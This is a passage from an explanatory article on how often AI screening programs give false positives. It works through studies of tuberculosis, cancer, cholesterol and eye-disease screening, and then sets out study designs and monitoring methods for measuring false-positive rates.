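Here (1 − *π*) / *π* is the number of people without the disease for each person who has it, *f* is the false-positive rate, and *s* is the sensitivity.

### Tuberculosis in young servicemen

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm*, trained a network on 54,221 normal chest radiographs and 6,768 from people with active tuberculosis of the lungs. They used a small set of held-back images to choose a lower threshold for 98 percent sensitivity and a higher one for 98 percent specificity. They then tested the network on six outside collections, in which 698 people had tuberculosis and 746 did not. Specificity ranged from 91.1 to 100 percent at the lower threshold and from 99.1 to 100 percent at the higher one. That amounts to 45 false positives at the lower threshold and 3 at the higher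 one among the 746 people without tuberculosis.

*Deep learning–based automated detection algorithm for active pulmonary tuberculosis on chest radiographs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) tested a network from the same research group on 19,686 Korean servicemen without symptoms, whose average age was 21. Only four of them had active tuberculosis, with five radiographs between them. The network flagged all five radiographs at both of its preset thresholds.

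| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity in the 2018 collections combined | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Specificity in servicemen | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| PPV in servicemen | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| False positives per true positive in servicemen | about 160 | about 14 |

Specificity therefore held up, although the 2018 collections were heavily enriched with tuberculosis cases. In four of them, everyone without tuberculosis had a CT scan that radiologists read as normal. These controls are too easy for evaluating a classifier meant for a chest clinic, but they resemble young recruits, who rarely have scarred lungs. Only 28 of the servicemen's radiographs showed any relevant abnormality.

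The two studies may not have used the same version of the network. The papers share several authors and the program's name, but the thresholds were 0.0266 and 0.5361 in the 2018 study and 0.16 and 0.46 in the study of servicemen. The team may have retrained the network or changed the scale of its output. The comparison shows that the group's approach carried over to healthy people, but not necessarily that a single, unchanged program did.

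Some of the false positives for tuberculosis showed other abnormalities. At the higher threshold, the network flagged about 74 radiographs, 19 of which showed a relevant abnormality. At most five of those 19 showed tuberculosis, so at least 14 of the roughly 69 false positives may have deserved a doctor's attention anyway.

### London's mobile X-ray unit

An older program did far worse in London, where a van with an X-ray machine visited hostels, prisons and drug treatment services between 2005 and 2010. In *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs* (2018), Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues ran the program, version 5 of CAD4TB, on images from 38,961 of the people screened, 87 of whom (0.22 percent) had tuberculosis. This version scored the texture of the lung tissue and the shape of the lungs, and was not a deep network.

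The team chose the threshold afterwards, using the same images, so that the program would find 95 percent of the cases. It found 83 of the 87 and wrongly flagged 17,218 of the other 38,874 people, a specificity of 55.7 percent and 207 false positives per true positive. Finding all 87 cases would have lowered specificity to 29.1 percent.

Conditions that mimic tuberculosis can't explain most of these errors. The screening service classified 1,586 people as having an abnormal radiograph but no active tuberculosis. Even if CAD4TB flagged all of them, it must have flagged at least 15,632 of the 37,288 people with normal radiographs, or 42 percent. More likely causes are the program's weaker ability to separate the groups (its AUROC was 0.90) and a threshold low enough to catch the faintest cases. The diagnosis rested on doctors' decisions to start treatment, and laboratory cultures confirmed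 only 61 of the 87 cases, so some of the others may have shown few signs of disease on the image.

The program's NPV was 99.98 percent, compared with 99.78 percent for a rule that called everyone healthy. Despite this small difference, the program missed 4 cases, while the rule would have missed all 87. Melendez and colleagues proposed using the program only to decide which images a person should read. A false positive would then lead to one reading by a radiographer, and the program would still have removed more than half of the reading work.

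### Tuberculosis programs with stricter reference standards

Recent results for tuberculosis are mixed. In the Ugandan programme, qXR had about eight false positives per true positive at the manufacturer's threshold. But its specificity was 94.8 percent, compared with 67 percent among the outpatients in Nepal at almost the same threshold. The software version may have differed, but the higher specificity is consistent with a population in which fewer people have other conditions that look like tuberculosis on an X-ray.

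*Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation* reports the results of screening 3,399 adults, with or without symptoms, in a Brazilian prison between February 2023 and May 2024. The team read the X-rays with a newer product from Lunit, the Seoul company that helped develop the 2018 network. Laboratory tests for the bacteria found tuberculosis in 139 people (4.1 percent). The software's AUROC was 0.89, whereas the 2018 network's ranged from 0.977 to 1.000 on its six collections.

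The cases or non-cases in the prison must have been harder to classify, and one likely reason is the reference standard. Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, observe that performance tends to drop when researchers judge a program against laboratory tests instead of radiologists' opinions. A laboratory test can find tuberculosis in someone whose radiograph looks almost normal, and a program can't be expected to detect disease that isn't visible on the radiograph.

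Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention trained a network on 152,012 radiographs from immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, all of whom must have a medical examination. These applicants tend to be healthier than hospital patients, but the researchers enriched the test set until half of its 8,000 images were abnormal. With radiologists' opinions as the reference standard, the AUROC for signs suggestive of tuberculosis was 0.97. Most applicants with abnormal images did not have active tuberculosis, because they had already received treatment or their sputum tests were negative. The network's "true positives" therefore include many people whom a tuberculosis programme would count as false positives after testing their sputum.

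### Lung cancer at routine check-ups

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI Can ID Lung Cancer on X-rays in Healthy Patients* describes a test of a Lunit program on chest radiographs taken between 2008 and 2012 at a centre in Seoul where people without symptoms have general health check-ups. The team used a threshold fixed in advance and counted only lung cancers visible on the radiograph.

| | First set | Larger screening group |
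|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 10,285 | 100,525 |
| Visible lung cancers | 10 | 47 |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 83% |
| False-positive rate | about 3% | about 3% |
| False positives per true positive | about 34 | about 77 |

The false-positive rate was stable, but the number of false positives per cancer more than doubled, mainly because cancer was half as common in the larger group. If every flagged person had a CT scan, the centre would do roughly 78 scans to find one visible cancer. If the team had included cancers that the radiographs didn't show, sensitivity would have been lower, but the number of false positives would have been similar.

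### Inherited high cholesterol in a million records

Screening software can also search medical records. Familial hypercholesterolaemia is an inherited condition that causes high cholesterol from birth and early heart disease, and most people who have it don't know. In *Performance and clinical utility of supervised machine-learning approaches in detecting familial hypercholesterolaemia*, Akyea, Qureshi and colleagues (2020) trained five kinds of model on a database of British general practice records and tested them on 1,006,943 other people from the same database, of whom 1,949 (0.19 percent) had a recorded diagnosis. Each model flagged people whose predicted probability of having the condition was above 1 in 250.

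| Model | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV if 1 in 250 have the condition | PPV at the recorded prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 10.2% | 72.6% | 90.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 4.3% | 58.3% | 95.8% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Ensemble (all the models combined) | 0.7% | 30.5% | 99.3% | 15.5% | 8.1% |

The three models had similar AUROCs (about 0.89 or higher) and the same nominal threshold, but the deep network flagged 14 times as many people as the ensemble because their predicted probabilities were distributed differently. The deep network found about 820 more of the diagnosed cases and produced about 94,000 more false positives, or 115 for each extra case. In an average practice, where about 2,640 patients have had their cholesterol measured, doctors would have 264 people to review with the deep network and fewer than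 20 with the ensemble.

The published PPVs assume that 1 in 250 people have the condition, about twice the share with a recorded diagnosis. Some of the apparent false positives are probably undiagnosed cases. But if 1 in 250 people had the condition and the deep network flagged undiagnosed cases as often as diagnosed ones, only about 1,500 of its roughly 101,000 false positives would be undiagnosed cases.

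### Mammography with radiologists in charge

The largest recent studies come from breast screening, and in most of them radiologists still decided which women to recall. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. The program assigned each examination to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the last three rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

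| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 340 | about 260 |
| False positives | about 790 | about 790 |
| False positives per cancer found | 2.3 | 3.0 |

With AI, the radiologists found more cancers and recalled about the same number of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarizes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. This is strong evidence about the program and radiologists working together, but it doesn't show how many healthy women the program alone would have flagged, because the radiologists could ignore its marks.

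Germany's PRAIM study was larger but was not randomized. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, so the groups screened with and without it differed from the start. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read the images and for the software's assessment of each examination.

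| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| PPV of a recall, unadjusted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| PPV of a recall, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| False positives per cancer found, adjusted | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The adjustment reverses the result for false positives. Before adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate and a lower PPV. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method with a comparison in which AI should have had no effect, and found an apparent effect of 0.8 percent. But the interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, so a moderate bias could remain. The Swedish trial also found that AI did not increase false positives, which makes the finding more convincing.

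PRAIM also recorded what the program did before the radiologists made their decisions. An alert appeared if a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

The program raised about ten false alerts for each cancer, but the radiologists kept most of them from leading to more tests. Only 337 women without cancer, or 1.7 per cancer, came back for more tests after an accepted alert.

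The program could also reduce false positives if radiologists did not read the examinations it labelled "normal", which were 56.7 percent of the total. Radiologists still recalled 3,067 women from this group, and 45 had cancer, which is 67 false positives per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the AI group's recall rate would have been 15 percent lower than the control group's, and its detection rate still 16.7 percent higher. No site in PRAIM tested this, and the study had no data on interval cancers, which would help show how many cases both the program and the radiologists missed.

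### Mammography software on its own

Tests of Google's system show more clearly how a program performs without a radiologist. In 115,973 past examinations from England, it had a specificity of 94.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the first human reader. Kelly and colleagues had set its thresholds for each service using earlier data. It produced about six false positives for each cancer, similar to the reader. The higher recall rates in the later London test imply a specificity of about 89 percent, so the false-positive rate had roughly doubled.

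Whether the system had more false positives than a human also depended on the women's screening history. Among women attending for the first time, the system flagged 7.1 percent and the first reader flagged 11.8 percent. Among women who had attended before, the system flagged more than the readers did. Readers can compare a returning woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, while the system analyses only the four new images. Readers don't have this advantage at a first visit.

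In PRAIM, where all of the women felt well, human readers with AI support recalled 94.9 of every 1,000 women at a first screen and 25.8 at later ones. That is about nine false positives per cancer at a first screen and three at later ones. A new screening programme, in which everyone is a first-time participant, is therefore likely to produce far more false positives than an established one.

### Eye disease in people with diabetes

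Programmes for diabetic retinopathy screen people who already have diabetes, and the eye disease may be common or rare among them. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes an evaluation of a Chinese network in 47,000 patients. The network had a sensitivity of 83.3 percent and a specificity of 92.5 percent for referable disease, which is retinopathy advanced enough to need a specialist. It classified 24.4 percent of the 40,665 people with usable images as having referable disease. If those accuracy figures hold for the whole group, about 22 percent had referable disease, and there was about one false positive for every three true positives. About 13 percent of the patients had no usable images and would need another examination.

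False positives outnumbered true positives by about ten to one at a diabetes service with less eye disease. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports on 1,051 consecutive adults with diabetes, photographed between April and December 2025. The program, DAIRET, labels each person "suspected" or "not suspected". An ophthalmologist who did not know its results graded the images and found referable disease in only 25 people (2.4 percent). DAIRET flagged all 25 and 246 others, a specificity of 76.0 percent.

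| Ophthalmologist's grade | People | Flagged by DAIRET |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 866 | 161 (19%) |
| Mild retinopathy | 160 | 85 (53%) |
| Moderate retinopathy (referable) | 25 | 25 (100%) |

People with mild disease made up 16 percent of those without referable disease but 35 percent of the false positives. Excluding them would have raised specificity to only 81.4 percent. The meta-analysis *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening* gives a pooled specificity of about 94.5 percent for AI systems that detect any retinopathy. DAIRET therefore seems either to be less specific than most of these systems or to have been tested on photographs that were harder to classify.

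DAIRET has more false positives per true positive than the Chinese network, and proportionally, prevalence accounts for more of the difference than specificity does. With its published accuracy, the Chinese network would have about 3.7 false positives per true positive at a prevalence of 2.4 percent, compared with 0.3 in its own population. DAIRET's lower specificity, partly offset by its higher sensitivity, raises the ratio from 3.7 to 9.8.

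### Pancreatic cancer on routine CT scans

Pancreatic cancer is so rare in the general population that even a very specific test gives more false positives than true ones. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presents PANDA, a deep-learning model for detecting the most common form of the cancer on CT scans taken without an injected dye. The researchers tuned its lesion detector to 99 percent specificity in cross-validation on the training data.

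| | Nine outside hospitals | Consecutive patients at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,337 | 16,420 |
| Prevalence of the cancer | 51% | 0.27% |
| Others who had a different pancreatic lesion | 36% | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity for the cancer | 90.1% | 95.5% |
| Specificity for the cancer | 95.7% | 99.8% |

Specificity rose because few of the consecutive patients had a lesion that can be mistaken for cancer. At the outside hospitals, PANDA wrongly classified about 112 people as having cancer. It can classify someone this way only after detecting a lesion, and it detected one in only about 20 people with a normal pancreas. At least 90 of the 112 must therefore have had a pancreatic lesion other than cancer.

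Among the consecutive patients, PANDA found 42 of 44 cancers and produced about 33 false positives, for a PPV of 56 percent. The patients had come for check-ups, emergencies, outpatient visits or hospital stays, so the cancer was about 20 times as common as in the general population. They attended the hospital that had supplied the training data, which may have made their scans easier for PANDA to classify.

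Cao and colleagues projected that screening 100,000 adults from a general population, 13 of whom had the disease, would produce 11 true positives and 100 false positives, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 10 percent. The projection assumes a specificity of 99.9 percent, which comes from testing an improved version of the model on 4,110 patients, after the researchers excluded false positives with other disease in or near the pancreas. At 99.7 percent, the lower end of the interval for that specificity, there would be 300 false positives and a PPV of 3.5 percent.

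Results from a hospital in Ningbo allow a rough check of the projection. According to The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear*, PANDA has analysed more than 180,000 scans there since November 2024 and raised 1,400 alerts. About 300 of these needed a follow-up examination, and about two dozen people had cancer. Roughly 8 percent of the follow-up examinations found cancer, which is close to the projection, but only 1.7 percent of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The number of cancers PANDA missed is unknown.

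A newer Mayo Clinic model looks for pancreatic cancer more than a year before diagnosis, when there is less to see. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports a false-positive rate of about 19 percent. Even in a high-risk group with a prevalence of 1 percent, that would mean about 19 false positives per cancer, assuming the model found every case. The model's developers have not yet tested it at a realistic prevalence.

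### What five or ten cases show about sensitivity

Several of these studies estimated the false-positive rate precisely but sensitivity very imprecisely. In the study of servicemen, the 95 percent interval for specificity at the lower threshold is about half a percentage point wide, while the interval for sensitivity is more than 50 points wide.

| Study | Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
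|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, servicemen | 5 of 5 radiographs | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| Lung cancer, first set | 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| Referable retinopathy, DAIRET | 25 of 25 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| Pancreatic cancer, PANDA | 42 of 44 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Lung cancer, larger group | 39 of 47 | 83% | 69% to 92% |

A network that detects 80 percent of tuberculosis cases would still flag all five radiographs about a third of the time. Two of the five came from the same man, so the five provide less information than radiographs from five different people would. In the first lung-cancer set, the program detected 90 percent of the cancers and the radiologist 60 percent, a difference of three cancers.

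Even a study with many cancer cases can overestimate sensitivity if it leaves out cancers that nobody caught at screening. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 91.3 percent when they counted only cancers found at that screening, but 54.1 percent when they counted all cancers found within 39 months. Its specificity was nearly the same, at 94.1 and 94.3 percent respectively.

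### Why the results differ

Within a single study, the choice of threshold made the largest difference. Among the servicemen, raising the threshold cut false positives from about 160 to 14 per true positive. Specificity stayed about the same or rose when the people without the disease were at least as healthy as those in the earlier test, as with the servicemen, qXR in Uganda and PANDA. It fell in London's breast screening, where the machines had changed.

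The rarity of the disease explains much of the rest. The radiologists in the Swedish trial had about four times the false-positive rate of the tuberculosis network at its higher threshold, but only a sixth as many false positives per true positive, because breast cancer was about 30 times as common. Where the studies did not report counts, the table gives figures calculated from published rates.

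| Screening study | People | Prevalence | Reference standard | Threshold | Specificity in an earlier or comparison group | Specificity in screening | False positives per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, servicemen | 19,686 | 0.02% | Diagnosed active disease | Preset, lower | 94.0% | 95.9% | 160 |
| Tuberculosis, servicemen | 19,686 | 0.02% | Diagnosed active disease | Preset, higher | 99.6% | 99.7% | 14 |
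| Tuberculosis, London | 38,961 | 0.22% | Decision to treat | Set on the same data | not reported | 55.7% | 207 |
| Tuberculosis, Uganda | 52,835 | 0.8% | Sputum test if score was high | Manufacturer's | 67% (Nepal) | 94.8% | 8 |
| Lung cancer, check-ups | 100,525 | 0.05% | Cancer visible on radiograph | Preset | 97% (first set) | 97% | 77 |
| Inherited high cholesterol, deep learning | 1,006,943 | 0.19% | Recorded diagnosis | Probability above 1 in 250 | not reported | 90.0% | 71 |
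| Breast cancer, MASAI | 53,043 | 0.8% | Cancer at screening or before the next | Radiologists decide | 98.5% (without AI) | 98.5% | 2.3 |
| Breast cancer, PRAIM | 260,739 | 0.6% | Cancer found after recall | Radiologists decide | 96.7% (without AI) | 96.9% | 4.6 |
| Breast cancer, Google, past examinations | 115,973 | 1.7% | Cancer within 39 months | Set on earlier data | 95.2% (first reader) | 94.3% | 6 |
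| Breast cancer, Google, first weeks in London | 3,678 | about 0.8% | Cancer found at screening | Set on 2016 data | 94.3% | about 89% | not reported |
| Referable retinopathy, DAIRET | 1,051 | 2.4% | Ophthalmologist's grade | Built in | not reported | 76.0% | 10 |
| Pancreatic cancer, PANDA | 16,420 | 0.27% | Pathology or clinical diagnosis | Set on training data | 95.7% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

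## Which study designs reveal the false-positive rate?

A screening classifier's false-positive rate is relatively cheap to measure because nearly everyone who attends screening is healthy. Measuring how many cases the classifier misses, or what doctors do with its results, takes larger and slower studies. The designs below are ordered roughly by cost, from studies that reuse stored images to randomised trials.

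### Reweighting an enriched test set

A team can correct the PPV from an enriched test set if it knows each group's sampling fraction, which is the share of the group's members in the screened population who were included in the test set. The team weights each person by one divided by that fraction, so a person from a group sampled at 1 in 100 counts as 100 people.

Suppose a programme has screened 100,000 people, of whom 500 have the disease, 5,000 have a condition that mimics it and 94,500 have neither. The team samples all the people with the disease, one in ten of those with a mimicking condition and one in 100 of the rest.

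| | In the programme | In the test set | Flagged in the test set | Weight | Flagged after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 500 | 500 | 350 | 1 | 350 |
| Mimic | 5,000 | 500 | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Neither | 94,500 | 945 | 19 | 100 | 1,900 |

In the test set, the classifier flags 169 of the 1,445 people without the disease, a false-positive rate of 11.7 percent, and its positive predictive value (PPV) is 67 percent. After reweighting, it flags 3,400 of 99,500, or 3.4 percent, and the PPV is 9.3 percent.

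The correction works because the test set includes every kind of person in the programme. If the team had left out people with mimics to get clear-cut negatives, the 945 healthy people would have had to represent all 99,500 people without the disease, and the team would have predicted about 2,000 false positives instead of 3,400. Reweighting could not fix this, because the test set would contain no results from people with mimics to weight.

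Large weights also magnify random error. The estimate of 1,900 false positives among healthy people is based on only 19 flagged images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 to 3,000.

Many archives lack the sampling fractions, but a team that builds its own test set can record them. In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) set out 15 principles for testing AI in screening, developed with experts from the UK National Screening Committee. They advise against picking cases and controls to reach a chosen ratio. For rare diseases they suggest a hybrid design, in which the team takes a consecutive series of participants and keeps everyone with the disease and a random sample of everyone else. However, the random sample contains a narrower range of people without the disease than the full series does.

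The RARE25 organizers' resampling has the same effect as reweighting, and the same limit. Jaspers and colleagues collected validation and test images from 12 medical centres, but all came from one model of endoscopy system, so the resampled PPV doesn't measure how the entries would perform on another. Performance can drop sharply on unfamiliar images. The University of Tokyo team's network had an average AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, but its AUROC on a separate development set was 0.771. Reweighting the cross-validation results would not have predicted that drop.

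A reweighted archive is good enough for deciding whether to test a classifier in a prospective study. It can also rule a classifier out, if even the corrected PPV is too low to be useful.

### Panels of healthy people, mimics and cases

If the sampling fractions are unknown, it is better to report a separate rate for each group. Researchers fix the threshold, then run the classifier on healthy people, people with conditions that resemble the disease, and people who have the disease. The first two rates show how often the classifier wrongly flags each group without the disease.

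To combine them into an overall false-positive rate, the service also needs to know how common the mimics are among the people it will invite. It may be able to get that figure from a survey or disease register, but not from the panels.

The mimic panel also contains only the conditions its designers thought to include. Results from earlier clinical use can help them choose. According to AGA's *AI system offers no benefit in upper endoscopy, study finds*, a program that looks for tumours and precancerous tissue in the stomach gave most of its false alerts on chronic inflammation, thinning of the stomach lining and other benign changes. About 18 percent of the patients in that trial had thinning or intestinal metaplasia, in which the stomach lining comes to resemble that of the bowel, and a panel of entirely normal stomachs would have left out both conditions.

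Panels are most useful for repeated checks. After an update to the classifier, a service can rerun the stored images to see whether the false-positive rate has changed. Testing a new scanner requires new images, which can come from healthy volunteers. Chalkidou and colleagues warn against using one test set to choose among many versions of a program, which they compare to running many statistical tests and reporting only the significant ones.

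### Everyone who attends

A consecutive single-gate cohort includes everyone who comes for screening during a set period. Conditions that mimic the disease, unusual anatomy and poor images appear in their real proportions, and researchers don't have to list them in advance. The study measures prevalence, the false-positive rate and PPV directly, without reweighting.

People return for screening every few years, so a cohort from a later year may include people whose earlier images helped to train the network. Such a cohort is not fully independent of the training data. Chalkidou and colleagues therefore consider a test at distant institutions more reliable than a later test at the same hospital. They also recommend testing at several centres, because equipment and populations vary.

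The study should report how many people had images the program couldn't analyse. An archive may not show this, since it may keep only the final, acceptable image. The UK breast screening programme's limit for recalls due to technical problems is 0.7 percent of women. If a program couldn't read 3 percent of women's mammograms and each of those women had to return, technical recalls would be more than four times the limit, even with no false positives.

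A cohort of 10,000 participants with a prevalence of 0.5 percent would measure a false-positive rate of 5 percent to within about 0.4 percentage points. But it would contain only 50 cases, so an estimated sensitivity of 90 percent would have a confidence interval from 78 to 97 percent. A cohort is therefore the natural choice for a service that mainly needs to plan its follow-up tests. Such a service can add a separate panel of early-stage cases to learn more about missed cases.

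### When nobody checks the negatives

Researchers running a cohort study still have to find out who is ill. Doctors usually examine people who test positive, but they have little reason to give a biopsy or a colonoscopy to someone with a negative result. If the analysis includes only people who had the reference standard, verification bias makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

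Suppose the hypothetical test, with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, screens 100,000 people, 500 of whom are ill. Everyone who tests positive then receives the reference test, as does a random sample of one in 25 of those who test negative.

| Test result | All ill people | All healthy people | Ill people checked | Healthy people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 450 | 4,975 | 450 | 4,975 |
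| Negative | 50 | 94,525 | 2 | 3,781 |

Among the people checked, sensitivity is 99.6 percent (450 of 452) and specificity is 43 percent (3,781 of 8,756), so the apparent false-positive rate is 57 percent instead of 5 percent.

The correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 uses the fact that the team knows everyone's test result, even if it doesn't know everyone's disease status. It estimates the share of healthy people separately among positives and negatives, then combines the two shares in their true proportions:

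False-positive rate = P(+) × P(healthy | +) / (P(+) × P(healthy | +) + P(−) × P(healthy | −)).

Here P(+) is 0.05425, and 91.7 percent of the people who tested positive are healthy. P(−) is 0.94575, and 99.95 percent of the sampled negatives are healthy. The false-positive rate is therefore 0.04975 / 0.995, or 5 percent. The calculation is equivalent to multiplying the number of checked negatives by 25, which turns the two missed cases into 50 and gives the correct sensitivity of 90 percent.

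The corrected sensitivity is still very uncertain because it depends on those two missed cases. The true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 180, which means a sensitivity between 71 and 99 percent. The false-positive rate stays at 5.0 percent throughout that range. Treating all the unchecked negatives as healthy would give almost the same false-positive rate, since so few of them are ill, but sensitivity would still appear to be 99.6 percent. For a rare disease, then, verification bias badly distorts specificity only when the analysis drops the unchecked negatives.

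The correction also assumes that the checked negatives are typical of all negatives, apart from differences the team has recorded and adjusted for. Random sampling ensures this, but if doctors choose whom to check, they may pick people with worrying symptoms. If that raised the number of cases found among the 3,783 checked negatives from two to ten, the team would estimate 250 missed cases and a sensitivity of 64 percent.

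Another remedy is to make the reference standard independent of the classifier's result. Nakao, Asai and colleagues (2026) did this for stomach examinations in *Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence for Transnasal Esophagogastroduodenoscopy in Clinical Practice*. Endoscopists took a biopsy from each lesion they found suspicious, whatever the program had concluded about it. The results therefore apply only to lesions that a doctor found suspicious, and not to the much larger area of stomach lining that they did not biopsy.

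Breast screening studies cannot biopsy a random sample of women. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend using biopsy results for women who were recalled and long-term follow-up for interval cancers in the others. Follow-up takes years and reduces verification bias without removing it. A short follow-up period misses slow-growing cancers, while a long one includes some that had not yet formed at the time of the screen.

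Follow-up is especially important when a program analyses old mammograms, because the human readers' decisions determined who had a biopsy. If the program flagged a cancer that the readers missed, it counts as a false positive until the cancer is diagnosed. In Kelly and colleagues' test of Google's system, counting cancers found later lowered sensitivity sharply but barely changed specificity.

### Silent trials

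In a silent trial, the classifier runs on each new examination while doctors work as usual without seeing its output. This shows how it performs with current scanners, current participants and the hospital's own software connections, which a test on archived examinations can't show. The London test of Google's system was a silent trial, and it revealed the high recall rates before the system could cause any unnecessary recall letters.

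*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform on which every model must go through a silent phase before clinicians can see its results. The platform logs each input and output, along with the time and model version.

A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the program, and nobody follows up the people whom only the program flags, some of whom may be ill. A second reader can review these people's images soon after the ordinary reading. This protects the participants and gives a better estimate of how many flags are false, although the trial is then no longer entirely silent.

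A silent trial is fairly cheap and carries little risk, so it makes sense before any launch and after any major change of equipment or software. If the disease is rare, even the first few weeks can give a good estimate of the false-positive rate without any diagnoses.

### Monitoring the share of people flagged

The formula that estimates prevalence from *r*, the share of people flagged, can also be solved for the false-positive rate:

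*f* = (*r* − *πs*) / (1 − *π*).

The sensitivity may be unknown, but it must be between 0 and 1. Therefore

(*r* − *π*) / (1 − *π*) ≤ *f* ≤ *r* / (1 − *π*).

Suppose a programme flags 5.425 percent of a large number of participants, and 0.5 percent have the disease. The false-positive rate must then be between 4.95 percent, if the classifier finds every case, and 5.45 percent, if it finds none. If prevalence is known only to be at most 1 percent, the range is 4.5 to 5.5 percent, which is still narrow enough for planning.

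In the clinic with 30 percent prevalence, the same test flags 30.5 percent of patients, and the false-positive rate could be from 0.7 to 43.6 percent. The method is also less informative for very specific classifiers. PANDA flagged about 0.46 percent of the 16,420 consecutive patients for pancreatic cancer, and 0.27 percent had it, so the false-positive rate had to be between 0.19 and 0.46 percent. It was 0.20 percent.

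Weekly counts of flagged people can reveal a problem quickly. If a service screens 1,000 people a week and normally flags 54, the count will usually vary between 40 and 68 by chance. A new scanner that increased all scores by a quarter of a standard deviation would raise the count to about 86. Disease could explain that rise only if prevalence had suddenly increased from 0.5 to about 4 percent, which is rarely plausible.

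Missed cases are very hard to detect with this kind of monitoring. If the classifier's sensitivity fell from 90 to 45 percent and nothing else changed, the weekly count would fall by about two. The overall count can also stay steady while false positives rise at one site and fall at another, so a service should track each site and machine separately.

### Detecting the cause of a shift

More elaborate methods try to identify what has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, conference proceedings, 2026) combines two comparisons between new images and a reference set. One compares the distributions of the classifier's scores. The other compares features extracted by a separate network that learned general features of images without diagnostic labels.

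Comparing scores and comparing features detect different problems. On mammograms, with 250 new examinations, comparing scores detected only 25 percent of the changes in the mix of scanners, while comparing features detected at least 80 percent with almost every network tried. On chest X-rays, comparing scores detected fewer than 5 percent of changes in the proportion of women. Comparing features was worse than comparing scores at detecting changes in prevalence, and detected fewer than half of them on average.

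If either comparison finds a difference, the method estimates the new prevalence from the scores, resamples the reference set to match it, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If a difference remains, the images have changed, and another comparison of the scores shows whether prevalence has changed too. With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified 95 percent of prevalence shifts and 85 percent of mixed shifts.

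The detector can't distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of participant, since both change the images. The experiments also used larger changes in prevalence than most screening services will see. A group of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 0.5 percent contains five cases, and ordinary variation in the scores would hide five more. The detector also gives a false alarm in about 5 percent of checks, or two or three times a year if a service checks weekly.

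An alarm from a monitoring system is a reason to investigate, but the change that triggered it may be harmless. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used to predict which patients with chronic illness were likely to need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. Clalit reran the model on data up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. According to the case study, the same change in a more influential input could have altered the predictions.

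A service still needs diagnoses to learn whether individual flags are correct. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) calls manual review of past records prohibitively expensive, and tests whether a group of language models can extract the diagnosis from radiologists' reports instead. Labels obtained this way cost less but are no more accurate than the reports. If a radiologist saw the program's alert before writing the report, the alert may have influenced the diagnosis, and the program would then seem to agree with an independent judgement.

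### Reading the same people twice

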